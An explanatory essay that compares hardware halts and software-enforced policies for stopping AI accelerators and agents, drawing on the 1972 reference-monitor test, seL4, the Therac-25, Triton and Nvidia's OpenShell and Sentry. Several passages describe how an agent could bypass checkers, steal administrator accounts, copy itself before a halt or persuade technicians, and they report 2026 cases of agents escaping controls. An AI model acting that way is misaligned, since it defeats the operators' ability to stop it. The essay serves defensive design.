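# Can a hardware halt for an AI chip be made impossible to bypass, and how does it differ from a software safety policy?

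## What a halt path is and how to state a claim about one

A halt path is the chain of parts that stops a machine, from the signal that calls for a stop, through a decision, to the part that carries it out. Heavy industry has standard versions. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of refineries and chemical plants, where automatic systems halt the process when conditions become hazardous.

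A hardware halt for AI usually stops an accelerator, a chip such as a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) that does most of the arithmetic in training and running a model. The accelerator depends on an ordinary processor, called the host, for programs and data, and on smaller nearby controllers that regulate its power, clock and temperature. A designer can attach a halt to the accelerator, the host or any of these controllers.

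A software-enforced policy is a rule that a running program applies. It holds only while the program runs unaltered and every action passes through it. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, give the usual reason for wanting something stronger than software: existing safeguards only constrain a model's behaviour, and a sufficiently intelligent model might get round them.

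Engineers can build a halt that software cannot bypass, and many laptops already contain one. Nobody can build one that is secure against every adversary, though, so "non-bypassable" means very little until the person using it names an adversary and lists some assumptions. The distinction matters now because US lawmakers want the Department of Homeland Security to be able to order an AI shutdown, as DW reported in July 2026.

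### Sensor, decision, actuator

A halt path has three parts. The first is a sensor or command that signals that a stop may be needed, such as a temperature probe, a program that flags a misbehaving AI agent, or a person pressing a button. The second is the logic that determines whether that signal counts as an order to stop, which may be a handful of gates or a very large program. The third is an actuator that cuts off something the machine cannot run without, usually its power or clock signal.

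Judging a halt requires looking at more than its actuator, the part that stops the computation. For example, a server holding eight accelerators might have a red stop button on the front and a relay that cuts their power. The relay is hardwired, meaning that its behaviour is set by circuits and wiring and no program or setting can change it after manufacture. When the relay opens, the computation ends, whatever the software was doing.

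But suppose the button connects to a small management controller instead of directly to the relay, and the controller operates the relay. The controller runs firmware, which is software stored in a device to run its lowest-level functions, such as starting the chip or responding to the power button. Manufacturers update firmware after sale to fix faults. Anyone who can install an update, or change a setting that the firmware reads, can change what the device does.

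Real power buttons work much like this. Under the UEFI Forum's *ACPI Hardware Specification*, which defines a standard interface between operating systems and power hardware, an ordinary press only raises an event, and software policy or the user's settings determine what happens next. For a machine that has hung, the specification adds a backup in which the hardware switches the machine off unconditionally after a long press. On some machines, a firmware setting can disable even this backup. NCR's *Enabling ONESHOT* describes such a setting and explains that someone might want it because an abrupt power cut can corrupt the operating system.

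Servers can go further and disable the power button. Oracle's *Setting the External Power Button Override Policy on x86 Servers* describes a policy under which pressing the button neither starts nor stops the machine, so administrators must use the management controller's web page or command line. The policy is meant to keep people from shutting down a server by accident. It is off by default on Oracle's supported enterprise servers and on by default on its supported cloud servers. The management command in openUBMC's *Set Front Panel Button Enables* (2025) also includes a flag that disables the power-off button.

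A halt with a hardwired actuator is still programmable if the decision to trigger it is programmable. An attacker with the administrator's password for the server with the red button could change the policy so that the button no longer triggers the relay, even though the relay itself is untouched and still works. Oracle's controller records policy changes in its audit log, so somebody could work out afterwards why the button did nothing, but the accelerators would have kept running in the meantime.

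The microphone in recent Mac laptops is an example of the other way to build one. According to Apple's *Hardware microphone disconnect*, closing the lid cuts off the microphone through a chain of hardware that runs no program. A sensor detects the closed lid through a physical property, such as a magnetic field or the angle of the hinge, and sends a signal directly to simple logic that nobody can reprogram. The logic steadies the signal, may wait up to half a second, and then disables either the lines that carry the microphone's data or an input the microphone needs to work, such as its clock.

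The company makes an unusually specific claim for this circuit. The disconnect is meant to stop any software, "even with root or kernel privileges", from engaging the microphone while the lid is closed, and that includes the firmware. A program's privilege level determines what the processor lets it do. An ordinary application can access only its own memory and must ask the operating system for anything else, while the kernel, the core of the operating system, can access nearly everything. Root is the administrator's account, which can usually change how the kernel behaves. Attackers who get in at a low privilege level try to reach a higher one. A safeguard that runs at one level offers little protection against hostile code at the same level or a higher one, but the microphone disconnect is a hardware circuit and doesn't run at any privilege level.

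Some lid sensors in this design need calibration, and a sensor that software could recalibrate might never register a closed lid. The factory therefore sets the sensitive values and locks them irreversibly. Manufacturers commonly do this kind of locking with one-time-programmable memory, on-chip storage made of fuses or antifuses that the maker can write once and nobody can rewrite. AI accelerators also have this memory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty mechanisms for controlling AI hardware, describes keys that Nvidia fuses into its H100 GPU at manufacture. The GPU relies on these keys at start-up to check that its firmware carries a valid signature. The fuses make the keys permanent, but the firmware can still change, and whoever controls the signing key decides what it changes to.

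### A test from 1972

The best test of whether a mechanism is "non-bypassable" comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that some of them might write hostile programs. The study describes a panel's solution, a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by any program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The panel set three conditions: the mechanism must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

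The third condition looks like a matter of good housekeeping, but the other two depend on it. If nobody can examine the whole mechanism, nobody knows whether it is tamper-proof or always invoked. Anderson is scathing about the alternative, which is to hire a "tiger team" to break in and see what happens. A successful break-in reveals a flaw. A failed one tells the owner only that the security of the system is unknown. (At the time of writing, no known team had failed.)

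The report also examines a machine that does not meet the requirements, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended, so the machine did not always invoke the check. Even if the operating system is counted as the monitor, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Several penetration exercises had already succeeded, so it was not tamper-proof either.

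These conditions apply to halts with little change. "Always invoked" means every way the accelerator can get power and keep computing goes through the interlock, the device that physically prevents operation unless a stated condition holds. A second power feed or a restart command that skips the check would violate this condition. "Tamper-proof" means the adversary cannot alter the sensor, the decision, the actuator, or the wires between them. "Small enough" means a reviewer can follow the entire chain and account for every state it can be in.

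The server with the red button fails all three conditions of the 1972 test. It fails the first two because an administrator can take the button out of the chain, and the third because a controller that serves its own web page is not small. The microphone circuit does well, going by its maker's description. The US standards agency NIST still lists a reference monitor among its security controls, in almost the same words as the 1972 test, according to the text reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*. None of NIST's baselines requires one, even the baseline for high-impact systems, which suggests the conditions are hard to meet in a general-purpose computer. A halt has a better chance of meeting them because its job is much simpler than an operating system's.

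Anderson also made clear that the test assumes the system knows who its users are, guards and locks protect the equipment, the communication lines are safe and the hardware works. The malicious user of 1972 worked at a terminal. The three conditions don't protect against someone who can open the cabinet unless the designer extends "tamper-proof" to cover physical attacks.

### Against whom

Ansari proposes three adversary tiers, which are levels of attacker access and resources that a guarantee can be stated against. In all three, the attacker is assumed to have physical possession of the chip.

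Tier 1 consists of commercial firms that want to escape licence fees or reporting rules. They mostly attack the logic by modifying firmware where the start-up checks are weak, disguising one kind of workload as another, or exploiting bugs in the code that validates licences. Signed firmware and properly enforced start-up checks can in principle counter these attacks, and high-end accelerators already have both in some form.

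Tier 2 consists of well-resourced groups outside government, working from a country that does not interfere with them. They can realistically carry out physical attacks, but only on selected chips. Such a group could recover secret keys from a chip's power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. It could also use fault injection, which means deliberately disturbing a chip so that it computes wrongly and, for example, accepts a licence it should reject. Some of these attacks need only commercially available equipment.

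Tier 3 is nation-states with laboratories for taking semiconductors apart. They can edit the circuits of a finished chip or reverse-engineer the whole design, but they cannot plausibly repeat this on thousands of chips one at a time. Ansari therefore worries more about a state inserting a backdoor during design, packaging or manufacturing, because the backdoor would then be in every chip of a production run.

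Today's products do not claim to hold against the upper tiers. Ansari quotes a RAND report on the H100's security features, which finds that they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) states more broadly that commercial accelerators' threat models exclude physical attacks. It adds that Nvidia's later Blackwell chips depend on a protected environment in the host processor for memory isolation and code verification. Anyone who builds a halt on those functions is therefore also relying on the host processor, whether or not they state that assumption.

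Ansari concludes from the tiers that absolute tamper-proofing is the wrong goal. Instead, circumvention should cost tiers 1 and 2 more than compliance would, and if a tier 3 state attacks its own chips, it should leave evidence that inspectors can find, as in international nuclear inspections. This is sensible for a treaty, where inspectors return and anyone caught cheating is penalized. It is much less useful in an emergency, because evidence found at next month's inspection comes too late to stop anything. A designer who needs the machine off immediately should not accept "tamper-evident" as a substitute.

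None of the tiers describes the adversary many people have in mind, the AI itself. An AI agent with full software access could hold every administrator's password, rewrite any firmware that accepts an update, and work without a break, but it could not cut a wire. Some of this has already happened. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* recounts how OpenAI's agents escaped their intended controls in 2026 and worked together to compromise the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform run by another company. They did not need physical access.

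This adversary resembles the malicious user at the terminal in 1972, but is more capable. A hardwired halt is strongest against it, because skill at writing instructions does not help if no instruction can reach the logic that cuts the power. The designer still has to check the assumption of "no hands" against what the agent can switch, since software operates physical equipment such as voltage regulators, cooling and the power distribution of a data centre. The agent could also persuade or pay a technician to open the cabinet. A claim that covers "any software" does not cover a person acting on the software's behalf, so the claim must also hold against a human attacker.

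### What stops, and whether stopping is safe

An agent that expects a halt might also copy itself to another chip before it happens. Even a perfect halt on the first chip would not stop that copy, so a claim about a halt has to state which chips the halt covers.

Feldgoise and colleagues divide kill switches by intervention level, from the hardware and physical infrastructure up to the software and communications that let an AI system act. Each level has an intervention owner, who has technical control of the switch there and may well not be the AI's developer. Each level also has a choice of intervention actions, some narrow and some broad, and the broader ones do more collateral damage. For example, an owner at the infrastructure level can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre, and an owner at the network level can cut off one address or a great many connections.

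Which of these actions is needed depends on the incident. For a malicious customer of a commercial model, the CSET explainer suggests blocking the customer's address or access, or disconnecting particular chips. An agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require different owners to coordinate several broad actions at once. Before anyone orders a stop, they need information that even a good relay cannot provide: where the incident is coming from, which action would end it with the least disruption, who owns that switch and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked.

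Stopping an AI system locally is far easier than stopping it globally. *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a September 2026 article in Scientific American, quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, as saying that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial. You literally unplug a cable." He called doing the same on a global scale almost impossible. Strong AI systems also run across many computers, as Axios points out, so there may be no single plug to pull even when the operator cooperates fully. If the scheduling software moves the work to another rack when a server shuts down, halting that server does not stop the model.

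A claim that a halt stops a model is a claim that it stops every copy. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how one country could monitor all copies of another's deployed model. The monitoring country would have to know about all of the computing that runs the model, which is difficult. They find it promising to use strong security to keep the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from leaving a data centre, and then to watch that data centre closely. If this works, halting the data centre halts every copy of the model. It cannot work for a model whose developer has published the weights, because nobody can recall them. Ansari notes a similar problem with training that runs over many scattered machines, which has no single point of control.

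Scope also affects the design of the signal. Petrie, in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), observes that an "off" signal can't be sent reliably to shielded, offline chips in unknown locations. The proposed remedy is a dead man's switch, which stops the machine unless it keeps receiving permission to run. Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI described the same idea to Hall as a message that must reach each chip every minute.

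Process engineers have learned not to assume, as the discussion above does, that a stopped machine is safe. Their standard for automatic safety systems, IEC 61511, defines the safe state as the "state of the process when safety is achieved". Instrumentation Tools' *What is Safe state?* explains that the definition avoids the word "stopped" because some processes are safe only while they keep running, and others have to go through a series of steps as they shut down.

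Stopping an accelerator is nearly always safe if nothing else depends on it, though the owner loses some work. If the model is steering a vehicle or managing a plant's cooling, cutting its power without warning may cause the accident that the halt was meant to prevent. A design is called fail-safe if losing power, a signal or a part makes it stop, but the term is accurate only if the systems that depend on it can handle the stop safely, for example by switching to a simpler controller.

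Ma and Forzani propose throttling a running GPU instead of shutting it down, by restricting the size, speed and bandwidth of one of its memory caches and the rate at which it can use its shared memory. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, similarly described a kill switch to Hall as a set of actions that can "stop, isolate, and safely degrade" a system. Slowing a machine down gives whatever depends on it time to adjust, but the machine is still running, and a slow agent with the right password can do a good deal of harm. A designer who chooses throttling should claim that it limits the chip's speed, not that it halts the chip.

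### A claim that someone can check

A checkable claim about a halt path has five parts: what stops, within what time, which adversary may try to prevent it, how long the halt lasts, and what assumptions it depends on. It can be written roughly as follows: "When this signal occurs, this equipment stops within this time and stays stopped until this event, even if this adversary tries to prevent it, provided that these assumptions hold." The table applies this template to the microphone and to an invented server whose designer has rewired the red button directly to the relay.

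| Question | Apple's microphone disconnect | Invented claim for an AI server |
|---|---|---|
| What stops? | The laptop's microphone. The camera keeps its connection, because the closed lid covers it. | All eight accelerators in one server. Other servers and other copies of the model keep running. |
| Within what time? | The logic may wait up to 500 milliseconds after the lid closes. | One second from the press of the button to the loss of power at the accelerators. |
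| Against whom? | Any software, including root, kernel and firmware. | Any software in the data centre, including an AI agent with every password. No claim against a person at the rack. |
| For how long? | As long as the lid stays closed. | Until a person turns a key on the front of the server. |
| Assuming what? | Mostly unstated. The sensor works, and nobody has altered the hardware. | The accelerators have no second power feed, the relay opens when it should, nobody has opened the case, and losing the accelerators endangers nobody. |

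Claims about halt paths often don't specify carefully enough how long the halt lasts. If software can restart the server a minute later, the halt is only a pause. If an attacker has physical access, the claim should also state how long the protection lasts once they start work, which may be hours or days.

Most of the engineering goes into the assumptions, because the claim can be false if any one of them fails, even when every component meets its data sheet. The invented claim would fail if a technician fitted a backup power supply that fed the accelerators directly, even though the button, the wire and the relay had not changed.

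The same questions can be applied to advertising. Axios quotes Salesforce's MuleSoft on its product Agent Kill Switch, which blocks the credentials an AI agent needs: "The kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it." Unlike many such claims, this one identifies an adversary, and the product has a definite scope, from a single request up to a whole company account. The sentence gives no time, duration, or assumptions. The most important assumption is that the agent cannot access the blocking software.

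## What a software-enforced policy can guarantee, on the same machine or a separate one

Whether an AI agent can bypass the software meant to block it depends on how that software works. Suppose the agent tries to send a file to an address outside the company that runs it. In a well-designed system, the agent cannot operate the network card itself, so it has to send a request to another program, the checker. The request identifies the program making it, the action, the file and the address. The checker compares these with a policy that lists what each program may do. If the policy permits the transfer, the checker sends the file; otherwise, it returns an error without sending it.

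The owner wants to guarantee that no forbidden action ever takes effect. If a forbidden file leaves the company anyway, either it left by a route that doesn't need the checker's approval, or the checker approved the transfer. The checker may have approved it because the policy permits something the owner wanted to forbid, or because it applied the policy wrongly.

That covers every case, so the guarantee can lapse only if the policy changes, the checker changes, or an action never passes through the checker. A policy or checker that was wrong from the start has the same effect as one altered later. The 1972 conditions rule out all three failures because nobody can alter the policy or checker of a tamper-proof mechanism, and every action must pass through a mechanism that the system always invokes.

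These lapses can happen without an attacker. An administrator may loosen a rule to end an outage and forget to restore it. A routine update may introduce a bug into the checker, or an engineer may add a second network connection for backups without thinking about the checker.

On a single machine, a software policy can be no more trustworthy than the kernel beneath it, because whoever controls the kernel can rewrite the policy, replace the checker or reach the network card directly. Guarding the policy and the checker with another rule, such as "only administrators may change these files", doesn't remove this dependence. Some program has to enforce that rule too, and that program has its own policy and updates to guard, and so on down to the kernel.

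### What software does better than a circuit

A circuit that cuts the power responds to one or two signals, while a software policy can depend on who makes a request, what they ask for and what happened recently. Most everyday decisions about an AI agent need this context.

OpenShell, an open-source program that Nvidia publishes for confining AI agents, can make fine distinctions between requests. Nvidia's *Policy Schema Reference* describes rules that let one named program read from a code-hosting site without changing anything there. An owner can also grant broad access to the site but forbid particular operations, and the prohibition takes precedence. To apply such a rule, OpenShell has to identify which program sent a request and parse the request. A relay in the power line cannot tell whether an agent is reading documentation or deleting a company's source code.

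If a software policy turns out to allow something dangerous, an administrator can also correct it on a thousand machines in an afternoon, whereas a mistake in a circuit stays until someone replaces the board or the chip. OpenShell runs each agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with its own restrictions. The rules about network access can change while the agent is running, but to change the rules about files or the agent's user account, an administrator has to destroy the sandbox and create another.

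The drawback is that attackers can use the same update mechanism that delivers corrections. Digital signatures limit who can install a new version of the checker, but an attacker who steals the signing key can install one too.

Software also lets its owner choose what happens when part of the check is missing, and the convenient choice is often less safe. OpenShell relies on a Linux kernel feature to restrict file access. If the kernel lacks this feature, OpenShell by default logs a warning and starts the agent without that restriction. A stricter option makes it refuse to start. Another option logs forbidden network requests but lets them through, which is useful for testing new rules before enforcing them. Nvidia documents these options openly, and there are good reasons for each. But two customers could install the same product with the same rules and get very different protection, so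 a reviewer has to check how the owner has configured it.

### A kernel with a mathematical proof

If a software policy is only as good as the kernel under it, the best case for software is a kernel that does exactly what its designers intended. The best-known candidate is seL4, which addresses the problem of bugs in mainstream operating systems. According to *seL4* (Heiser, 2026), these systems have tens of millions of lines of code, and programmers typically leave one to three bugs per thousand lines. Even if quality has improved, such systems must contain thousands of faults.

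seL4 has only 10,000 to 12,000 lines. It is a microkernel, which means that it leaves everything it can, including file systems, networking and the software that operates devices, to ordinary programs running on top of it. Those programs have no special privileges, so a fault in one of them need not endanger the others.

The seL4 kernel is small enough that its developers could prove mathematically that its code follows its specification, a precise description of what each kernel operation should do. A computer checked every step of the proof. According to the seL4 project, the code behaves exactly as specified "and nothing more". On some chips, a further proof shows that the compiler translated the code faithfully into processor instructions, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

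Other proofs cover security and show that the kernel stops a program from changing data without authorisation (integrity), interfering with other programs' access to resources (availability), or learning other programs' secrets (confidentiality). Not every type of chip has every proof. In March 2026, Heiser listed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors as pending. The verification company Proofcraft has since finished it, according to *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*.

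A software halt would depend mostly on integrity and availability. If the checker and a hostile agent both run on seL4, integrity means the agent cannot overwrite the checker or its policy. Availability means the agent cannot use up the memory the checker needs. Processor time is a harder problem, because a checker waiting behind a busy agent may act too late. A newer configuration of seL4 lets the designer cap the time each program can use. In March Heiser expected its verification to finish in 2027. In July the seL4 project (2026) announced a proof of functional correctness for this configuration on one processor family, 64-bit RISC-V, with work on 64-bit Arm continuing. A designer who promises a software halt within a stated time would need to check which configuration the proof covers.

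Heiser estimates that the first proof took 11 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines, for 8,500 lines of code. He also reports that the effort grows with the square of the size of the specification, so a specification ten times as long would need about a hundred times the work. This is a good practical reason for the old requirement that a checker be small.

The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code since it completed the proof in 2009. In 2021 the US defence research agency DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to take over a drone running seL4, and none succeeded. By Anderson's standard, a failed break-in is weak evidence of security, and the proof is much stronger evidence.

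However, any proof about software depends on assumptions about things outside it. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the kernel's proofs. They include that the hardware works correctly, is within its operating conditions, and has not been tampered with. The proofs also assume there are no errors in a few hundred lines of handwritten low-level code or in the roughly 1,200 lines that start the kernel.

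Some of these assumptions have already turned out to be false. The July 2026 release fixed three security flaws, two of which affected both verified and unverified configurations. Those two flaws were in code that the proof assumes is correct. One let a program with enough permissions crash the whole system, and the other let one program's data in a particular processor register leak into another's or overwrite it. The third flaw let an attacker run code with the kernel's own privileges, but only in an unverified configuration. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't rule out crashes caused by code it assumes is correct.

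The proofs also rely on the assumption that only the processor reads and writes memory directly, or that any other device that does so behaves properly. This matters in an AI server because an accelerator normally copies data to and from the host's memory without involving the host's processor, and a badly written driver could let it overwrite the kernel. Heiser describes confining a device with an IOMMU, a circuit that limits which parts of memory the device can reach, but the designer has to include one and configure it correctly.

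Heiser says "all bets are off" if the hardware is faulty or someone has physically manipulated it. His examples include radiation, running the chip too fast, and over-exercising its memory, which a program can do without anyone touching the machine.

People must still choose the policy, and if the designer gives the agent permission to write to the checker's memory, seL4 will enforce that permission perfectly. The proof also doesn't stop someone from installing a different kernel. For a fixed, sensible policy on sound hardware, seL4 comes closer than any other general-purpose kernel to preventing all three of the ways a software guarantee can fail. But AI servers mostly run Linux, and Heiser's article reports that seL4's verification applies only to a configuration using a single processor core.

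### The Therac-25

The standard example of designers trusting ordinary, unproved software to serve as an interlock is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstruct six accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses. Some of the patients died and others were seriously injured.

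The Therac-25 could treat a patient with either electrons or X-rays. Making X-rays required a far stronger electron beam, which struck a metal target instead of the patient. A turntable moved the target into place. The main danger was that the strong beam might come on when the turntable was in the wrong position. The earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that guarded against this whatever the computer did. The Therac-25 relied on software for much of that protection.

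An operator at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, typed the wrong treatment mode in 1986 and quickly corrected it. Only part of the program registered the correction, so the machine set itself up inconsistently and delivered a huge dose. The same fault injured a second patient there three weeks later, and both men died.

A different fault caused the last accident, at Yakima in Washington state. Before each treatment the program made many passes through a set-up routine, and it tested the turntable's position only when a counter in memory was not zero. Each pass added one to the counter, which was stored in a single byte and so returned to zero after 255. The program therefore skipped the test on every 256th pass. The operator happened to start the beam on one of those passes, and it came on with the turntable's position unchecked.

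*The Therac-25 Incidents* points out that the Therac-20 had the same software error as the one behind the deaths at Tyler, but its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. Leveson and Turner describe a physicist in Chicago who noticed that whenever a new group of students began using the Therac-20 and typed in unusual ways, the machine blew fuses and tripped its circuit breakers, which was a nuisance but injured nobody.

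The interlocks hid the fault because they worked. The manufacturer reused parts of the earlier design, and years of safe operation made the software look trustworthy, though much of that safety came from the circuits around it. The manufacturer's safety analysis for the Therac-25 estimated a one in a hundred billion chance that the computer would select the wrong beam energy, and Leveson and Turner could find no justification for the figure. A designer who fits an interlock should also record every time it trips and find out why. Otherwise someone may see a record without accidents and conclude that the interlock is unnecessary.

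After the accidents at Tyler, the manufacturer first told hospitals to remove the cap from the key that operators used to go back and correct an entry, and to tape the key's contacts open. The eventual repairs included a hardware circuit that could shut off the beam independently of the computer.

Leveson warns in *Medical Devices* that only partial information exists about how the company developed and checked its software, because nobody officially investigated the accidents. Leveson and Turner call the case fairly unusual for involving coding errors; most computer-related accidents came from mistakes in the requirements, such as a situation nobody had thought of. A proof like seL4's would catch a coding error but not a missing requirement, because the code would match a specification with the same gap. An independent interlock can help with both, as long as its designer thought of the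 right hazard.

Industry has only partly learned the lesson. Leveson's thirty-year retrospective, *The Therac-25*, observes that software often controls the hardware backups that machines still have. The server whose red button goes through a programmable controller has this defect.

### Moving the check to another processor

A designer who wants to keep the flexibility of software can at least use a separate-processor check, which runs the policy on a different chip from the workload, with its own memory and operating system. An agent that takes over its host's kernel still has no direct access to the checker.

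Demand for such designs grew during 2026, when several leading AI labs reported that agents had broken out of their test environments and reached systems that should have been off limits (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia launched its own design in September and expanded it in October. It combines OpenShell, which runs on the same Nvidia Vera CPUs as the agents, with Sentry, which runs on a BlueField-4 data processing unit, a networking device with its own processors.

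OpenShell comes first in the path of a request. According to Nvidia's *How OpenShell Works*, a supervisor component sets up the restrictions and then launches the agent inside them. The agent's requests to outside services go to a proxy, which uses a policy engine to check them and forwards only those the policy allows. The agent never holds the real passwords for these services. OpenShell adds them to requests as they pass through, so an agent that bypassed the proxy would be unable to log in to many services. This gives no protection for services that need no password.

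Another component, the gateway, stores the policies and sends updates to each supervisor. If an update fails to arrive, the supervisor keeps using the last good configuration, so a broken connection doesn't leave the agent without rules or stop its work. This makes sense for ordinary running but less so in an emergency, because if an operator tries to impose a stricter policy over a broken connection, the old, looser one stays in force. A dead man's switch, by contrast, stops the machine when the connection is lost.

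It is not entirely clear how separate the supervisor is from the agent. Nvidia's documentation puts it inside each sandbox workload, with the agent as a restricted process beneath it, but an October article by Nvidia (2026) describes it as running "completely separate to the sandbox". The design may have changed, or the word "sandbox" may just mean something different in each source. Anyone who relies on OpenShell needs to know which description fits their installed version, because an agent that breaks out of its own process gets much closer to a supervisor in the same environment.

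That article also describes a "policy prover", which checks that the permissions in a policy stay below a ceiling the organisation has set. This offers some protection against careless or malicious policy changes, but the ceiling is itself a setting that somebody must be able to change.

Sentry is there in case the host's software fails. In the design Nvidia (2026) describes, the agent's programs run on one set of processors and the AI model that directs them runs elsewhere. The BlueField-4 sits on the only path between them, so whenever the agent asks the model what to do next, both the request and the answer have to pass through it.

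Sentry uses a proxy called DOCA Tower to read the traffic between the agent and the outside, in both directions, and apply access rules to it. Another component, DOCA Argus, examines the host's memory from the BlueField-4 to describe the environment the agent is running in. Neither relies on the agent's own reports of what it is doing. The proxy can hold a message until it has checked it, but a program that watches memory can only respond to something that has already happened.

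*Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents* (Gibson, 2026), which closely follows the company's announcement, reports that if an agent tries to move outside its software boundary, Sentry "quarantines and stops it in milliseconds". *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (Pogorelec, 2026) attributes the same figure to Nvidia. The figure is Nvidia's claim about its own product, and it applies to an agent that visibly crosses a boundary. An agent that misuses its legitimate access might go unnoticed for much longer, and the response time would be counted only from the moment Sentry recognised a problem.

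Sentry can do much to contain an agent because it sits on the path to the model. If it cuts that path, the agent's programs get no further instructions. But a script that the agent started earlier may not need any, so it could keep running. The accelerators that run the model would also keep working, perhaps for thousands of other users, so a designer who needs to stop a chip will need another mechanism.

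### What "in silicon" means here

Descriptions of Sentry differ. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia built the AI factory*, calls it a "hardware-based watchdog", and Nvidia writes of enforcement "in silicon". But in its technical description, Nvidia first calls Sentry a "security software framework".

Both descriptions can be accurate. Networking hardware can apply a rule to every message very quickly, but software has to give it the rule first. According to Nvidia, in Astra, a related system for BlueField-4, the policies reside on the data processing unit, and software there loads them into networking hardware, which enforces them. A hardware circuit blocks the message, but a program can change what the circuit blocks, so it is not hardwired in the sense that matters for a halt.

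Sentry's components are also ordinary software. Nvidia's deployment guide describes how to install Argus as a service through Kubernetes, a common system for distributing and updating software across many machines. An operator with thousands of servers can then repair a fault in all of them at once, but anyone with enough authority over the Kubernetes system could also remove or replace Argus.

Isolation still brings a large benefit. Kerravala recalls a critical flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which the security company Wiz disclosed in 2025, that let a program escape from its container. A container is a closed-off environment that shares the host's kernel, so an escape can put every safeguard on the host at risk. A checker on a BlueField-4 would still be intact after such an escape, and the attacker would need a second, different way to break into it.

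The same flaw shows that Nvidia's security-related software can have serious bugs too. Sentry also has to read messages that the agent writes, and any program that reads an adversary's messages might have a bug in how it interprets them. A relay that accepts only an open or closed contact has no messages to interpret, so it can't have this kind of bug.

The three ways a software guarantee can lapse therefore apply to Sentry too, although each is harder for the agent to bring about. An administrator can change the policy, an update can change the checker, and an action can avoid the checker if there is a path that bypasses the BlueField-4, perhaps because someone has added another network card or installed a small model on the host. The owner has to keep the server wired and configured so that the BlueField-4 remains the only path.

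A system like this could fairly claim that once Sentry detects a violation, the agent loses access to its model within a stated number of milliseconds and doesn't get it back until an administrator restores it, even if the agent controls the entire host. This holds only if the server has no other path to a model, nobody has altered Sentry's software or policies, and the BlueField-4 is working. The guarantee is much stronger than any a checker on the host could offer, but weaker than Apple's claim for its microphone circuit, which holds against any software.

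### A safety controller that attackers could reprogram

A 2017 break-in at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia showed how much can be assumed in the word "provided". Like most such plants, it had a safety system separate from the computers that ran the process day to day. The safety controllers monitored the process and would shut it down if conditions became dangerous. They were kept separate so that a fault or an intrusion in the ordinary control system should not affect them.

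The attackers reached a workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers. From there they used malware, now known as Triton, that could reprogram the controllers over the plant's network. In a report published that December, FireEye, the security company that investigated, said some controllers had detected a mismatch between the copies of the program on their redundant processors. Those controllers went into a safe state and shut down the process, which led the owner to investigate. If the attackers had made no mistake, they might have left the plant with safety controllers that looked normal but did nothing in an emergency.

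The controllers ran on separate hardware and did a separate job, but they were not independent of an intruder on the network, who could send them new programs. The manufacturer had anticipated this and given each controller a physical key switch, which engineers were supposed to turn to the programming position only while loading a new program. The switch was in that position during the attack.

In a separate-processor check on AI hardware, the system that installs the checker and sends it policies plays the role of the engineers' workstation. If the same accounts administer both the agents' hosts and the data processing units, an agent that steals one of those accounts can log in and change the policy like any other administrator, without having to defeat the isolation between the chips. Separate accounts and a separate management network make this much harder. So does requiring two people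 to approve each change, as long as the agent cannot impersonate both.

A physical switch that blocks all updates gives stronger protection, because a stolen password can't turn it. But somebody then has to visit the machine for every correction, which loses much of software's appeal, and an operator with thousands of servers will be tempted to leave updates enabled. Anyone who claims that a separate processor can stop an agent should list every person and machine able to reprogram that processor and say whether the agent could reach any of them.

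## Wiring the halt so that no software can reach it

Anyone who can reprogram a separate processor can also make it ignore an emergency. To prevent this, a designer has to build the halt from parts that run no program, as in the server whose red button connects straight to a relay. The designer also has to decide what to cut off, what happens when a wire breaks and how the machine stays off, and make sure no forgotten setting lets software bypass the halt. Factory engineers have handled these questions for decades because their machines can crush people, and most of their answers apply to AI hardware.

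### Where to cut

Many factory motors get their power from a frequency inverter, a device that switches electricity on and off very quickly so that the motor can run at any speed. A microprocessor in the inverter works out the pattern of pulses that controls the switching. Werner, Zilligen and colleagues (2019), in *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters*, list five places where an engineer can intervene to stop the motor:

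- a contactor (a heavy-duty relay) between the mains and the inverter
- a contactor between the inverter and the motor
- a circuit that keeps the pulses from reaching the inverter's power transistors
- a signal that tells the microprocessor to stop making pulses
- an instruction to run at a speed of zero

All five stop a healthy motor, but the last two depend on the microprocessor. Machine designers grade safety functions from performance level a, the lowest, to e. Werner and colleagues rate the stop signal to the microprocessor at b or below when it is the only safeguard, and most machines need a higher level.

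The pulses travel from the microprocessor to the transistors through optocouplers, which pass a signal as light. A circuit can block the pulses by removing the optocouplers' supply voltage, so none reach the transistors even if the microprocessor keeps producing them correctly. Drive manufacturers commonly use circuits like this to provide Safe Torque Off, a function that keeps the motor from receiving any power that could turn it.

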